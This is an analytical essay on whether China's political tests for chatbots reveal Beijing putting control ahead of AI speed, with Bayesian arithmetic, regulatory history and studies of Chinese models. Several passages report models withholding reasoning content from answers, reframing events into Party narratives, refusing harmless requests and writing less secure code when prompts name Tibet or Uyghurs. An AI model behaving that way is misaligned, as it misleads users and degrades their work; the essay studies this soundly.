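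In 2023 Chinese officials chose to require political tests for chatbots. If they thought the tests would delay China by a year, they preferred control to a year of progress, but if they expected almost no delay, they never had to choose between control and speed. The rule shows only that officials valued the control it gave them more than the progress they expected to lose, and outsiders have to guess both amounts.

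Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, describes a similar difficulty in diplomacy and compares it to an algebra problem with several unknowns. China may want the South China Sea for natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity. Some of these motives would worry the United States much more than others, but China's behaviour looks the same whichever motive it has.

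### Three ways to rank control and speed

"Control first" could describe at least two different sets of priorities. In the stricter version, speed matters only when the options offer equal control. Economists call this a lexicographic preference, because a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* defines it as absolute priority for one good, so that no amount of the other can make up for having less of it. In the looser version, officials insist on a minimum level of control, and once a model reaches it they care about speed. A government that doesn't put control first might instead give up a little control whenever it values the time saved more.

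Suppose that China's best chatbot is six months behind the best American one, and that a political test would delay its release by three months. Suppose also that officials care about both control and speed. They value the control the test gives them at 100 points, and they measure the harm of being behind by squaring the lag in months, because each further month hurts more than the last. Without the test, the harm is 36 points. With it, the lag is nine months and the harm is 81 points. The test adds 45 points of harm, which is less than the 100 points they gain in control, so they keep it.

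If the test took twelve months, the lag would be eighteen months and the harm 324 points. The test would account for 288 of those points, and these officials would drop or loosen it. They might also drop the three-month test if the American lead grew. If China were already eighteen months behind for other reasons, the test's three-month delay would raise the harm by 117 points, from 324 to 441.

Finally, suppose a lighter test becomes available when China is six months behind. The test takes one month and gives slightly less control, worth 90 points, which still meets the minimum.

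| Situation | Control always wins | Control is a minimum | Officials trade one for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test takes 3 months, rival 6 months ahead | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Test takes 12 months, rival 6 months ahead | Keep | Keep, but look for a faster way to reach the minimum | Drop or loosen |
| Test takes 3 months, rival 18 months ahead | Keep | Keep, but look for a faster way to reach the minimum | Drop or loosen |
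| A lighter test could replace the 3-month one, rival 6 months ahead | Refuse the lighter test | Switch | Switch |

All three governments impose the test when the delay is short and the rival is close, so an observer who sees only that situation can't tell them apart.

Even the longer delays don't perfectly separate officials who would trade control for speed from those who wouldn't. Officials who would trade, but valued the control at 500 points, would still keep the test in each of the first three situations. They might also think that a country far behind has little left to lose, so a growing American lead would make them more patient with the test.

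The strictest ranking of control over speed doesn't fit China well, since a model can pass the main test even if a tenth of its answers fail. A serious defence of the control-first view therefore has to treat control as a minimum requirement.

### How far the rules should change anyone's mind

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the retired CIA analyst Richards Heuer tells intelligence analysts to judge evidence by its "diagnosticity", meaning how well it helps them decide between the possible explanations. Even evidence that fits a theory perfectly can have almost no diagnosticity if it fits the rival theory nearly as well.

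A little arithmetic shows how this applies to the content controls. All the probabilities here are illustrative. Take two hypotheses: that Beijing puts control first, or that it cares about both control and speed and the rules look cheap to it. Someone who starts out undecided gives each a probability of 50 percent. Suppose that China would be 95 percent likely to adopt its political tests if it put control first, and 90 percent likely if both mattered and the tests looked cheap. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "control first" once we know about the tests is:

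(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) = 0.475 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 0.51

The tests have moved our undecided observer from 50 percent to about 51.

More rules of the same kind add little evidence. Six rules with the same probabilities would bring the figure to 58 percent, and only if each were independent evidence. China's AI rules are not independent, since the same agency wrote most of them and copied large parts from one to the next.

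If China had no political tests for chatbots, the view that Beijing puts control before speed would be hard to defend. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, calls this kind of check a hoop test. A theory must pass it to remain viable, but passing doesn't prove the theory.

Nobody can measure these probabilities. Fairfield (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, accepts that qualitative researchers can't fix such numbers unambiguously, but argues that writing them down helps to locate a disagreement. For example, someone who thinks the tests looked expensive in 2023 would say that a government that cared about both control and speed was much less likely to adopt them, with perhaps a 30 percent chance. That change alone raises the probability of "control first" to 76 percent. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what officials thought the tests would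 cost, which quoting the ban on subversion can't settle.

### What better evidence would look like

If officials withheld a capable model for political reasons, that would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the chance of seeing such a case is 60 percent if Beijing puts control first, but only 10 percent if it cares about both control and speed. One case would then raise our observer's confidence that Beijing puts control first from 51 percent to about 86 percent.

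A delayed release would show that Beijing puts political control before speed only if the model was otherwise ready, the company had enough chips to serve its users, and the political tests caused the delay. A company that lacked computing power might be glad to let people blame the censors. Officials would also have to know that they were holding back one of the country's best models. Otherwise, the delay would show carelessness more than priorities.

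A test that officials kept after someone had shown them that it caused a lasting lag would be even better evidence, because we would no longer have to guess how long a lag they expected. The lag has to be lasting because a government that cares about both control and speed might accept a year's lag while its engineers looked for a solution. It also matters whether officials had an alternative. If they kept a slow test when a faster one gave nearly the same control, they may have wanted the small amount of extra control, or the bureaucracy may have been slow to change.

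Nobody has yet pointed to a clear case of either kind. How much this counts against the control-first view depends on whether control and speed have ever conflicted. With the same illustrative numbers, an observer who knew that officials had released a leading model despite serious trouble with the tests should lower their estimate for that view from 51 percent to about 32. But if the best Chinese models have always passed without much trouble, neither hypothesis predicts a withheld model, and the estimate should stay at 51.

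### Whose priorities?

So far we have treated "Beijing" as a single actor with one ranking of priorities. But we would expect a content regulator like the CAC to put control first whatever Xi and his colleagues wanted, so its April 2023 draft may not reflect their priorities. Outsiders easily mistook the draft for settled policy. Brussee (2026), in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*, notes that ten experts discussed it in an online forum that April and none explicitly raised the possibility of a major overhaul. The CAC published a substantially overhauled version 64 days after the consultation closed.

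The CAC also has ties to the leadership. Brussee describes it as in practice a Party body that sits under the Central Propaganda Department and issues regulations in the name of the state. Sheehan found that in the first wave of AI regulation, the CAC took its concerns to the Party's Central Committee and drafted rules once the Committee had approved the subject. Because approving a subject does not mean approving every clause, a CAC draft shows that the leadership wanted some control of a technology, but it does not show how much progress the leadership would give up for that control.

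Brussee also compared the drafts and final versions of 25 CAC documents up to the end of 2023, measuring how many of their distinct words the two versions shared. The typical overlap was 53 percent where the CAC had weak political preferences, as in consumer protection, and 78 percent where it had strong ones, as in censorship. Documents with more signatories also tended to change more. The rules on generative AI fit this pattern, ranking second in the agency's history for both number of signatories and amount of change.

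This suggests, but does not prove, that other parts of the government can get the CAC to change its initial position. Twenty-five documents are a small sample, and Brussee decided which subjects counted as politically sensitive. A cybersecurity regulation with thirteen signatories barely changed. Sheehan adds that the CAC routinely brings in other ministries at the final stage to win their support, so a long list of signatories doesn't always mean that they disagreed about the text.

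The final version may not express the leadership's ranking either, because agencies with different aims bargained over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1986 result by Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause, who showed that no method of merging several rankings can meet four reasonable-sounding conditions and still produce a complete and consistent ranking. A government may therefore have no stable order of priorities even if each of its agencies has one, and what it does can depend on which agencies take part in a decision.

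The aims of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) are also broader than its reputation suggests. In October 2025, it and the NDRC, the planning agency, issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which encourage government offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting.

### What officials expected in 2023

Whoever made the decision, we have to judge it by the costs they foresaw. They could reasonably have expected chatbot companies to cope with the controls, because China's internet companies had coped with censorship. MERICS recalls that in 2000 President Clinton compared Chinese attempts to censor the internet to trying "to nail Jello to the wall". Chinese internet companies went on to comply with the censors and build what MERICS calls the world's most vibrant digital economy. In August 2023, MERICS also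 thought the final rules were unlikely to kill innovation.

The headline of Cai's article on the April draft, *AI developers must 'learn to dance with shackles on'*, also suggested that the rules would burden developers. Sheehan called the draft's requirement that output be true and accurate a potentially insurmountable hurdle. But both warnings concerned the draft, which the CAC softened before the rules took effect.

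Officials may not have had a good estimate of how expensive the tests would be. When CAC staff first met companies to discuss their algorithm filings, they reportedly understood so little of the technology that the companies resorted to metaphors to explain it. If the tests later proved expensive, officials may have misjudged them in 2023 without meaning to sacrifice anything. Cheap tests wouldn't show whether officials would have required expensive ones.

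Later decisions are more informative. By the time the safety standard took effect in November 2025, officials had seen more than two years of testing and could have dropped the political questions. They kept them, but what this shows about their priorities depends on how much delay they had seen by then.

Official statements of principle help even less. Officials with any of the three rankings could just as easily have written the Interim Measures' promise of equal emphasis on development and security, so it shouldn't change our observer's mind. Even a promise to put security first could mean either stricter tests or faster models, since Brussee points out that falling behind the United States could also be a security risk.

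### Rules as signals of restraint

Some people go further and treat the content controls as a sign that China would hold back in a race. In international relations research on how states can show peaceful intentions, Yoder argues that a gesture is credible only if it would require a sacrifice from a state that didn't mean it. Political tests for chatbots don't meet this standard if they require little sacrifice. Even if China were secretly determined to race, it would still want chatbots that didn't attack the Party, and would test them.

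The tests are in one way better evidence of Beijing's priorities than a diplomatic promise. Beijing wrote them for Chinese companies, not to reassure Washington, so it had little reason to make them misleading.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, says leaders can make a signal costly in two ways. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their hands, so that they suffer if they break their word. The content controls do little of either, because companies pay for much of the testing and the government can rewrite the rules within months, as it did in 2023.

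Intentions can also change. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that a state's aims may shift when new leaders take over or when it has the chance to gain far more power. China's aims could shift for the same reasons. Leaders who would accept a three-month delay to a chatbot might refuse the same delay to a system they thought would decide the balance of power. Yoder also warns that states under pressure often behave more cooperatively than they will once the pressure is gone. A country short of advanced chips gives up less by being cautious, because it couldn't have gone at full speed anyway.

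### A reply on behalf of control first

Someone who believes that Beijing puts political control first can accept all of this and still believe it. Our observer started out undecided, but nobody who has followed the Party for long would. The Party's doctrine of political security and its treatment of private companies might justify starting at 80 percent confidence that control comes first. The content controls would then raise that only to 81 percent, so the conclusion would rest mostly on the Party's record.

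The pattern of concessions also supports the control-first view. In 2023 the CAC gave way on accuracy and paperwork but not on politics, as a government with a political minimum would. Sheehan writes that the "overriding" goal of China's AI regulations is to shape AI to serve the Party's agenda, above all its control of information. Brussee concludes that consultation doesn't fundamentally alter the system's priorities. But a government willing to trade some control for speed might have made the same concessions if the political clauses did little to slow AI development and the accuracy clauses slowed it more.

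A better reply is that a government that cares deeply about political control will try to avoid having to choose between control and speed. It will test models early and often, so that companies build them to pass from the start. No finished model will then be held back for failing the political questions, and critics who demand such a case as proof will never see one.

This is a good explanation of why such a case might never appear. But leaders who seldom have to choose between control and speed have little reason to slow down, so it also makes the control-first view much less useful for predicting whether China would race.

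## What the rules have cost in quality and time

The political tests burden companies even if officials never hold back a finished model. A chatbot trained to pass the tests may give worse answers, and its maker may have to wait months before the public can use it. Whether officials have had to choose between control and speed depends on how much worse the answers are and how long the delays last.

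### How Chinese models answer political questions

The damage is easiest to see in answers about politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had individually blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, except Baidu's Ernie Bot, for which they couldn't collect the full number.

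When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 percent of them, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when they did not refuse, and more of their answers were completely wrong. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely wrong, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models that Pan and Xu could score. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

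Regulation aside, Chinese models might do badly on such questions because they are weaker in general, or because they were trained on text from an already censored Chinese internet. Pan and Xu checked the first possibility with 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that the government lets people discuss. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller there, which a general weakness wouldn't explain. To check the second, they also asked the questions in English. The models refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if Chinese training text were part of the cause, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

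Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. The rules might explain the difference, but ChatGLM's university origins might explain it just as well, and it is only one model. Pan and Xu warn that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the censorship. Three of their four Chinese models also date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to what Chinese chatbots do now.

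A later paper, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), better addresses the objection that Chinese models are just cautious in general. It tested ten models on political requests that were identical except for the country, which was China, a foreign country or an invented one. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the country was China, which general caution would not explain. They also refused requests to help organise people more readily than requests to criticise the government, even when the gathering would be peaceful and support the government. Earlier research had found much the same pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerate a good deal of complaint but suppress calls for collective action.

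This still can't separate the effect of regulation from the effects of a company's own caution or its training data. Liu and colleagues also found that the overall gap in refusals between Chinese and American models depends on which models one compares. Chinese developers differ a great deal. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts, most of them about Tiananmen.

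How often DeepSeek withholds content depends heavily on what one counts as withholding. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara collected 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese censors have removed. In February and March 2025 they asked DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on each one. It returned an error message or a blank for 12 topics (1.9 percent). For another 72 (about 11 percent), the answer contained none of the topic's key words, although the model's reasoning (the notes it writes before it answers) had included them. Neither happened with any of the 20 harmless topics used for comparison, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage.

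Much of the difference between these figures and Pan and Xu's 36 percent probably comes from definitions. Pan and Xu counted a short apology as a refusal. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks as hard refusals, and an apology that never named the topic would have fallen into their second group. Qiu and colleagues also used a milder list, which included the economy, the environment and technology, and they detected no censorship on the last two. Pan and Xu's questions were heavy on dissidents and protests.

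A comparison of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its answers suggests that the model often left out relevant material that appeared in its reasoning. Such omissions are a defect in a political reference work, but they are a different problem from a model never having learned the facts.

### From refusing to reframing

A model that refuses less isn't necessarily less censored. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models 16 hostile questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese. The model from September 2024 refused one question, the one from April 2025 refused four, and two from February 2026 refused none. But an AI judge scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure Party talking points), and the average rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5. On matching questions about Western events, such as the shooting of students at Kent State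 University, all the models scored about 1.

Sixteen questions and one AI judge are weak evidence, because small samples can mislead badly. In Frank's own wider survey of models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than matching Western ones when the test had eight questions. With 32 questions, the difference was nine points.

A much larger study of models that can read images found a similar shift. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, collected 200 images on politically sensitive subjects and asked models to describe them or, in some trials, to introduce the subject by name. Over four generations of Qwen, the share of answers that advanced the official narrative rose from 4.8 percent to 7.2, then 21.4, then 33.0. Refusals fell from 9.0 percent to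 5.4, then 2.0, before rising to 4.6. One answer described a column of tanks on the avenue beside Tiananmen Square as a military parade. The AI judges used to classify the answers missed more than half of the cases that human experts flagged, so the real shares are probably higher.

Yang and colleagues tested only small open-weight models, and the four generations differ in size and design as well as in political behaviour. Still, Alibaba would have had good reason to train its models this way, because the safety standard penalises chatbots that refuse too much. Neither study shows that the standard caused the change, and companies also have a commercial reason to reduce refusals, which customers dislike.

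Reframing is worse than refusal for a user who wants to know what happened in 1989, because a refusal at least shows that something is missing. But reframing hurts the company less, because its chatbot can pass the test and still be fluent and helpful on nearly everything its customers want. Anyone who tracked only refusals might wrongly conclude that Beijing had relaxed its political rules.

Chinese models can also give the official account when nobody asked for it. In April 2026 a researcher at CEIAS, a Bratislava institute that studies Asia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to Chinese official positions in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter.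 When the researcher asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi's answer soon turned to China's commitment to peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, the four models inserted a significant amount of such material in 24 percent of answers in English and 59 percent in Mandarin.

The topic of a question mattered more than the country it was about. Questions about food, geography and most economic and technological subjects got clean answers, except when they involved Taiwan. Asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Alibaba's Qwen began by saying that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. The researcher ran each question once, had an AI model score the answers, and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to outside hosts. Some hosts may add their own instructions, so a user who went to Moonshot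 or DeepSeek directly might have seen different answers.

Toner, Xiao and Ding were at least partly right that keeping a chatbot off forbidden subjects makes it less useful on permitted ones. A foreign ministry would be unwise to rely on these models for a briefing on Estonian minority policy. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because inscriptions on the rocks nearby praise Mao.

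### Mathematics, science and code

Censorship would keep China from the frontier only if it made models worse at the skills companies use to measure progress, such as mathematics, science and programming. Bad answers about Estonia wouldn't be enough. One way to test for wider damage is to train a censored model to answer political questions freely and see whether it improves at anything else.

The American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 this way and called the result R1 1776. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* gives scores for a smaller version of the model before and after the retraining.

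| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship of sensitive topics (lower means less) | 80.53 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 70 | 70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.52 | 88.40 |
| DROP (reading and reasoning) | 84.55 | 84.83 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 65.2 | 65.05 |

The censorship almost disappeared, and no other score in the table changed by more than 0.3 points. If the political training had made the model worse at mathematics or science, we would expect at least one of those scores to rise sharply.

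Microsoft also retrained the full-sized R1. *MAI-DS-R1* reports that the new model answers nearly all of the previously blocked questions in a set of 3,300 prompts and does about as well as the original in general knowledge and reasoning. It also reports that Perplexity's version did significantly worse than Microsoft's on a Chinese-language mathematics test. Perplexity's retraining seems to have caused this, and the result gives no sign that the censorship had hurt R1. Both companies were testing their own products and wanted to show that they had removed the censorship without harming the model. But a large improvement in mathematics would have been excellent publicity, and neither company reported one.

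These comparisons cover only part of the possible harm, because retraining a finished model mostly reverses what its developer did late in the process, and the safety standard's rules on training data apply much earlier. A company that discards a discussion forum over its politics also loses what people wrote there about plumbing or programming, and a few weeks of retraining can't restore that. Perplexity's table is especially unhelpful for measuring this loss, because most of the smaller model's training data never went through a Chinese filter. DeepSeek made that model by training Llama, Meta's American model, on R1's answers.

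A proper experiment would require training the same model from scratch twice, once on filtered data and once on unfiltered data, which would be extremely expensive for a frontier model. It would also require counting the staff and computing power used for question banks, labelling and repeated tests, because the rules can make a model more expensive to build without lowering its scores.

One report, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), describes political censorship affecting ordinary technical work. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave DeepSeek-R1 fifty programming tasks and varied only who the code was for, which was irrelevant to the task. The model wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned nobody in particular, and the share with severe flaws rose to 27.2 percent when the code was for an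 industrial control system in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43 percent, which the company rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to less secure code, and R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases.

CrowdStrike suggests that R1 learned during its political training to associate these names with something bad, and that this association affected its work in general. The company admits this is a guess, and it doesn't think DeepSeek meant to sabotage anyone. A few of the 121 customer descriptions it tested might have looked unusually bad by chance. An AI judge scored the code, although its scores matched a human's on 91 percent of a small sample. CrowdStrike also sells protection against security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the findings.

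The effect, if it is real, appeared when the prompt named a group or place that the Party considers sensitive. Without such names, CrowdStrike found R1 a very capable programmer. Engineers who use a model to write training software have little reason to mention Tibet, so this flaw would hardly slow frontier research. Political training would be more worrying if it also distorted a model's work on tasks nobody had thought to test, and a study that starts with a list of sensitive names can't rule that out.

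### Waiting for approval

The time lost to the rules is harder to establish. Sheehan writes that the testing requirements initially slowed the release of Chinese models, and that some companies waited several months to learn whether regulators would let them launch. Others saw the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial uses of AI. Sheehan doesn't name any of these companies, so it's impossible to tell whether China lost a future DeepSeek or a few firms that would have failed anyway. A company that gave up when it saw the filing requirements may also have lacked the money to train a leading model.

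Sheehan thinks the process has since improved and describes enforcement as "far more streamlined and reasonable". Officials have now spent years designing tests with companies and reviewing the results. The number of completed filings has also grown, reaching 611 by November 2025, according to CEIAS.

| Period | Generative AI filings completed | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August to December 2023 | 64 | 14 |
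| 2024 | 238 | 20 |
| January to November 2025 | 309 | 28 |
| December 2025 to October 2026 | 634 | 58 |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that the figure of 611 runs to the end of November. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China accepted 133 services, or about 66 a month. Another 224 apps and functions completed the lighter registration.

The totals measure how many services get through in a given time, so they don't show whether companies now wait a quarter as long as they did in 2023. In a steady queue, the average wait equals the number of applicants waiting divided by the number who leave each month. If the CAC completes 60 filings a month and 120 companies are waiting, then Songhe, the imaginary chatbot company, can expect to wait about two months. If 600 companies are waiting, it can expect to wait about ten, even though the CAC's monthly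 totals would be the same. Filings could even quadruple while waits grew longer, if applications grew faster still.

The CAC's notices don't say when each company applied, so they can't show how long companies waited for approval. They also leave out companies that failed the tests or gave up, which are the ones the rules hurt most. Even an average wait would be of limited use, because China's position at the frontier depends on a handful of developers. Officials might approve those developers' models quickly while a provincial bank's chatbot waited a year, or they might examine the leading models more carefully because so many people would use them.

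The regulator has let 1,245 chatbots through, so it can't have been trying to keep them scarce in order to watch each one closely.

A wait for approval also doesn't set a company back by the same amount of time. Songhe's researchers can train the next model while officials examine the current one, so a three-month wait might set its technology back by a few weeks, or not at all. The company still loses income and the lessons it would have learned from its users, which hurts a small start-up more than it hurts Alibaba. The setback would be greater if investors lost patience and Songhe couldn't pay for the next round of training.

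### Catching up under heavier rules

Any delays didn't leave China's best companies far behind. Sheehan cites this against Americans who say regulation would give China the lead, and argues that regulation matters much less than capital, research talent and computing power. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies like Alibaba have the engineers and equipment to build on a large scale.

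Sheehan gives some of the credit to the way China regulates, which officials describe as "small, fast, flexible". They issue narrow rules on one problem at a time, reuse tools from earlier rules, and leave many details to technical standards. On this account, the content controls did less damage than a single comprehensive law might have done, because officials could correct mistakes as they went. That is plausible but can't be tested directly, because China did not pass such a law in 2023.

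By the summer of 2026 a Chinese company was again close to the lead in AI. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In August Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reported that it ranked third on the Vals Index of AI models, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. It was also much cheaper to run than the leading American models.

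Third place in a ranking could mean a few weeks behind the leader or most of a year, and a lot may have changed in this industry since August. Public rankings also leave out models that companies keep to themselves or share with only a few customers. Sheehan's example of America's recovery is Mythos, an Anthropic model with extraordinary abilities in cybersecurity. Parrack estimates that the American lead in research is only a few months, which fits Kimi K3's ranking well enough. But this is one writer's judgement, and the lead in products may be larger or smaller.

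Nobody has measured how much of that gap comes from the content controls or from any other single cause. American companies have far more money and computing power, and either could account for a few months on its own. China's supply of researchers narrows the gap. If China is five months behind, the chip shortage might have set it back eight months and the rules one, with talented researchers making up four. The same gap would result if the shortage accounted for six months and the rules three.

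We can learn a little about the rules' effect from how the gap between Chinese and American companies changed over time. It narrowed after the Interim Measures took effect, and American companies then regained some ground while, by Sheehan's account, Chinese enforcement was becoming more reasonable. If the rules were the main influence on China's position, we would expect roughly the opposite, with China slipping when the rules were new and clumsy and gaining as they improved. So something else must have moved the gap more than the rules did, though the rules could still have made it a little wider throughout.

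The size of the gap also puts a rough limit on how far the rules can have set China back. With so much less computing power, China would probably have done no better than draw level with the United States even without content controls. If so, the rules can't have set its leading companies back by more than the whole gap, which on Parrack's estimate is a few months, and the chip shortage must account for some of that. Someone who thinks an unregulated China would have taken the lead can reject this limit, but would have to explain how China could have led with a fraction of the chips.

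China's success therefore shows that the rules weren't prohibitive for its strongest companies. The rules could still have slowed those companies or made their models worse, and some of the companies that dropped out may have become excellent developers too.

By November 2025, when the safety standard renewing the political tests took effect, officials had seen DeepSeek-R1 join the world's best models and were approving more services than ever. They had little reason to think the tests were holding the country back, so keeping them doesn't show that officials would have accepted a long delay.

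### What became of the 2023 prediction

Eva_B's prediction that Chinese models would be weak, or that a strong one would be shut down, has failed on both counts. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 are not weak. The CAC has taken action against thousands of lesser AI products, but it is not known to have shut down a leading model over a political answer.

The companies that left for industrial AI come closest to what Eva_B expected. They apparently decided that a general chatbot wasn't worth the trouble, and turned to the narrow products that Eva_B thought the Party preferred. But enough companies stayed, and the strongest of them avoided both weak models and shutdown in a way Eva_B hadn't considered, by training models that do well in mathematics and programming but give evasive or official answers on politics.

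Eva_B was right that no company could make its models perfectly obedient. One of the models Frank tested was GLM-4, a small open-weight model from Zhipu. It refused three of the 16 hostile questions, and its answers to the rest averaged 1.08 on the five-point scale, which is almost neutral. Zhipu's public chatbots may well behave differently, since a company can add filters to its own service. Still, Zhipu released a model that discusses the Party's most sensitive subjects in Chinese in fairly neutral terms, and the company listed on the stock market in January 2026.

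## Whether content rules reach frontier development

Zhipu may have had little trouble publishing GLM-4 with such neutral answers because it released the model as a download rather than a chatbot. The Interim Measures regulate services offered to the public, and companies do most frontier work long before they offer one. If they can do that work without passing a political test, the tests can do little to keep China out of a race, however much the leadership cares about politics.

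### From raw data to the Chinese public

| Stage | Do the content rules apply in law? | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Only if the company offers a public service | Companies that hope to launch have reason to filter from the start |
| Training | Only if the company offers a public service, and with no limit on a model's size | A shortage of chips is probably the tighter limit |
| Use inside the company | No | Engineers can use a model as soon as it works |
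| Military or government use | No, unless the public can use the system | The buyer presumably sets its own conditions |
| Release abroad | No, but separate export rules now apply | Many models keep their political training |
| Release to the Chinese public | Yes, in full | The CAC reviews the model and app stores check the filing |

Some duties apply during research and development. Article 8 of the Chinese central government's Interim Measures requires providers that label data at this stage to write clear labelling rules, check samples of the labels and train the labellers to comply with the law. But the Interim Measures define a provider as someone who offers a service, so Article 8 doesn't bind a laboratory that uses its models only internally.

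Military work is even further from the CAC's tests, because a system that plans supply routes for the army isn't a service to the public and its developer needs no filing. China has publicly accepted at least one limit on military AI, but it doesn't concern content. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, China and the United States have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

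Internal use matters most for a race, because a company can use a strong model to help build a stronger one. Suppose Songhe, the imaginary chatbot company, finishes a model in January that programs much better than anything it has launched. Its engineers can use the model to write experiments, find faults in training software and produce practice problems for the next model. If the public version fails the refusal test in March, they can keep using the model internally. Songhe might do its research faster for a while, because chips that would have served millions of chatbot users are free for experiments.

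Companies already do something close to this. MiniMax says AI writes most of its new code, and the Interim Measures don't require companies to write code with the same model they offer the public. Officials also know that companies have unreleased models. AsiaOne reports that when the authorities met developers in 2026 to discuss restricting access to the most advanced models, the discussion covered unreleased ones. The restrictions under discussion concerned foreigners, not the companies' own engineers.

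Open-weight releases offer a better test of what the Party fears, because anyone with the right equipment can retrain such a model to say forbidden things, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently didn't consider them an unacceptable risk. Webster doubts that dissidents could do much with them. The best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts.

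If Webster is right, the Party's political fear is mostly about what reaches the public. That would seriously weaken the argument that putting control first would keep China away from the frontier, because that argument depends on the Party fearing powerful models themselves.

### How launch rules can affect training

A content rule that formally applies at launch can influence what a company builds from the beginning. Companies don't usually build one frontier model for themselves and another for the public, because training even one is expensive. If Songhe hopes to sell its model in China, it will filter the data before training, so its own engineers will get the filtered model too. Songhe also needs income to pay for the next model, and its home market is the natural place to earn it. A company that doesn't expect its model to comply may never start training it.

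This is true of ordinary commercial development, and the testing requirements drove some companies out of generative AI. But filtering out political material mainly affects political knowledge, which an engineer hardly needs to write training software. Songhe may also lose some useful technical pages to the filtering.

A rich company could also separate the two models in a cheaper way than training both at full scale. It could train a large model on everything it can lawfully collect, keep that model inside the company, and train a smaller public model on its filtered answers. DeepSeek trained Llama on R1's answers in much the same way. The smaller model would still have to pass the tests, and the company would have to pay for both models.

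Chinese AI companies vary a good deal in how much they depend on the Chinese public for revenue. DeepSeek is connected to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, which gave it a possible source of money besides chatbot subscriptions. Other companies can sell to foreign customers or supply Chinese factories with models for their staff. A start-up that relies on a consumer app has fewer options.

In a race, the state could also replace the missing revenue. If Chinese leaders decided they had to reach some capability before the United States, they could pay for a laboratory that served no public customers, and the Interim Measures would give them no reason to wait. The revenue argument applies better to fast following, where progress depends more on what many companies can earn. The content controls could therefore slow China's normal pace a little while doing almost nothing to prevent a deliberate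 race.

### Guarding people, investors and model weights

Beijing also has controls that apply directly to developers. Besides the screening of DeepSeek's investors, Singer and Sheehan cite reports that authorities in Zhejiang province told headhunters to stop recruiting the company's staff. The employees who surrendered their passports reportedly had access to information that officials might classify as state secrets. Singer and Sheehan also mention directives telling leading Chinese AI researchers not to travel to the United States, where they might inadvertently share sensitive information.

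Such measures could slow DeepSeek down. Researchers who can't travel miss conferences and contact with foreign colleagues, and a company that can't choose its investors freely may raise less money. But the ban on headhunting keeps a successful team together, and the travel limits make it harder for foreigners to learn what the team knows. A government may guard its researchers because it fears what they are building or because it wants to develop it before other countries do. The United States kept its atomic scientists under close watch during the Second World War while it was trying to build a bomb as fast as it could.

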